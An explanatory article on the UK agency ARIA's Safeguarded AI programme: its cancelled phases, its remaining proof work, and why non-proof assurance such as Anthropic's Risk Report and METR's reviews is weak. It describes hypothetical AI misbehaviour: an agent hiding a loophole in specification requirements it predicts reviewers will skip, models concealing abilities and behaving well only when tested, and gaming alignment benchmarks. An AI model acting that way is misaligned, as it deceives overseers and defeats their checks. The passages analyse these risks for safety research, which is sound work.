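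Ammann still wants the tools to describe physical systems such as power grids, medical devices and epidemics, including cases where people do not know the probabilities. She also wants to move proofs from files to a database that thousands of AI agents can use at once. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so each agent could safely build on the others' results. She compares this to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that year, so any new project would have little time.

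### What ARIA left untested

The machine-learning work would have tested whether developers could train a competitive AI that provably meets a specification. The second phase of applications would have tested whether anyone could describe a real physical system cautiously enough for a guarantee to hold and precisely enough for the guarantee to be useful. ARIA cancelled both before they started, so they produced no evidence either way.

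Only ARIA has given an account of the reasons, and a funding agency would prefer to say that circumstances had changed than that its plan was too hard. But the timing supports ARIA's account on machine learning. Dalrymple made his decision before applications had closed, on the grounds that the work had become less valuable.

According to ARIA, the HASH team used the first phase of applications to interview more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, build mathematical models of how medicines move through them, and begin working with companies to test possible uses. This work helps to show where a guaranteed system would be useful. Hatfield-Dodds and others had asked for a demonstration that a guarantee holds up in a realistic physical setting. The HASH work did not provide one, and ARIA dropped the phase most likely to do so.

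Some of the theoretical work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates as active, along with several projects on languages for describing complex systems. The funded work closest to MIRI's mathematical tradition was Kosoy's project on the learning theory of AI safety. The page lists it as closed, which may only mean that it reached its planned end.

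ARIA learned more about the prospects for adopting safeguarded systems. Dalrymple's strategy needed enough time for demonstrations to persuade people, and it needed dangerous models to stay in the hands of a few companies. According to ARIA, the programme could no longer count on either. That is a setback for the strategy, though no operator ever rejected a finished safeguarded system.

### Assurance without proofs

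Dalrymple's original proposal allowed for the AI that made the plans to be hostile, because people would check everything it produced. Ammann is more cautious about how much checking can achieve. She writes that the benefit of using AI still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", and she leaves open "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

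A proof checker will reject a hostile AI's false proofs, but the programme also aims to have AI help write specifications. Suppose AI agents draft 1,000 requirements for a control system, and people have time to examine 100 closely. If one requirement contains an accidental mistake, they have a 10 per cent chance of examining it. A hostile agent that can predict which requirements they will examine will put a loophole in one of the other 900.

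It therefore matters how much anyone knows about the alignment of the models that ARIA's teams may use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed arguments on the subject. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low and supports this rating with a chain of eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong concealed abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. The claims rest on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models rather than mathematical proof.

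Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if three such claims were all false, and each had a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the three were independent, the risk would be 0.1 per cent. But a model that could tell when people were testing it might conceal its abilities, hide its aims and behave well when monitored. All three claims would then be false, and the risk could be as high as 10 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

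Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

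Assurance of this kind weakens as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that Anthropic had previously rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse. In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

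These weaknesses also affect any agreement to slow AI down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Some researchers and industry leaders wanted AI development as a whole to slow down, and people began to discuss how outside evaluators could verify companies' commitments. Cotra worries that this is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even for the next few months.

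Whether this is an obstacle depends on what the parties agree to. If they agree to stop training larger models, inspectors need to find the chips and check what they are doing. That is difficult but doesn't require a theory of alignment. If they agree to continue only while the risk stays below a limit, inspectors need a way to measure the risk. A gatekeeper with a sound world model would have provided a way to do this for the systems behind it. A verified firewall does not, because it limits only what can get into a network, not what an AI might do elsewhere.
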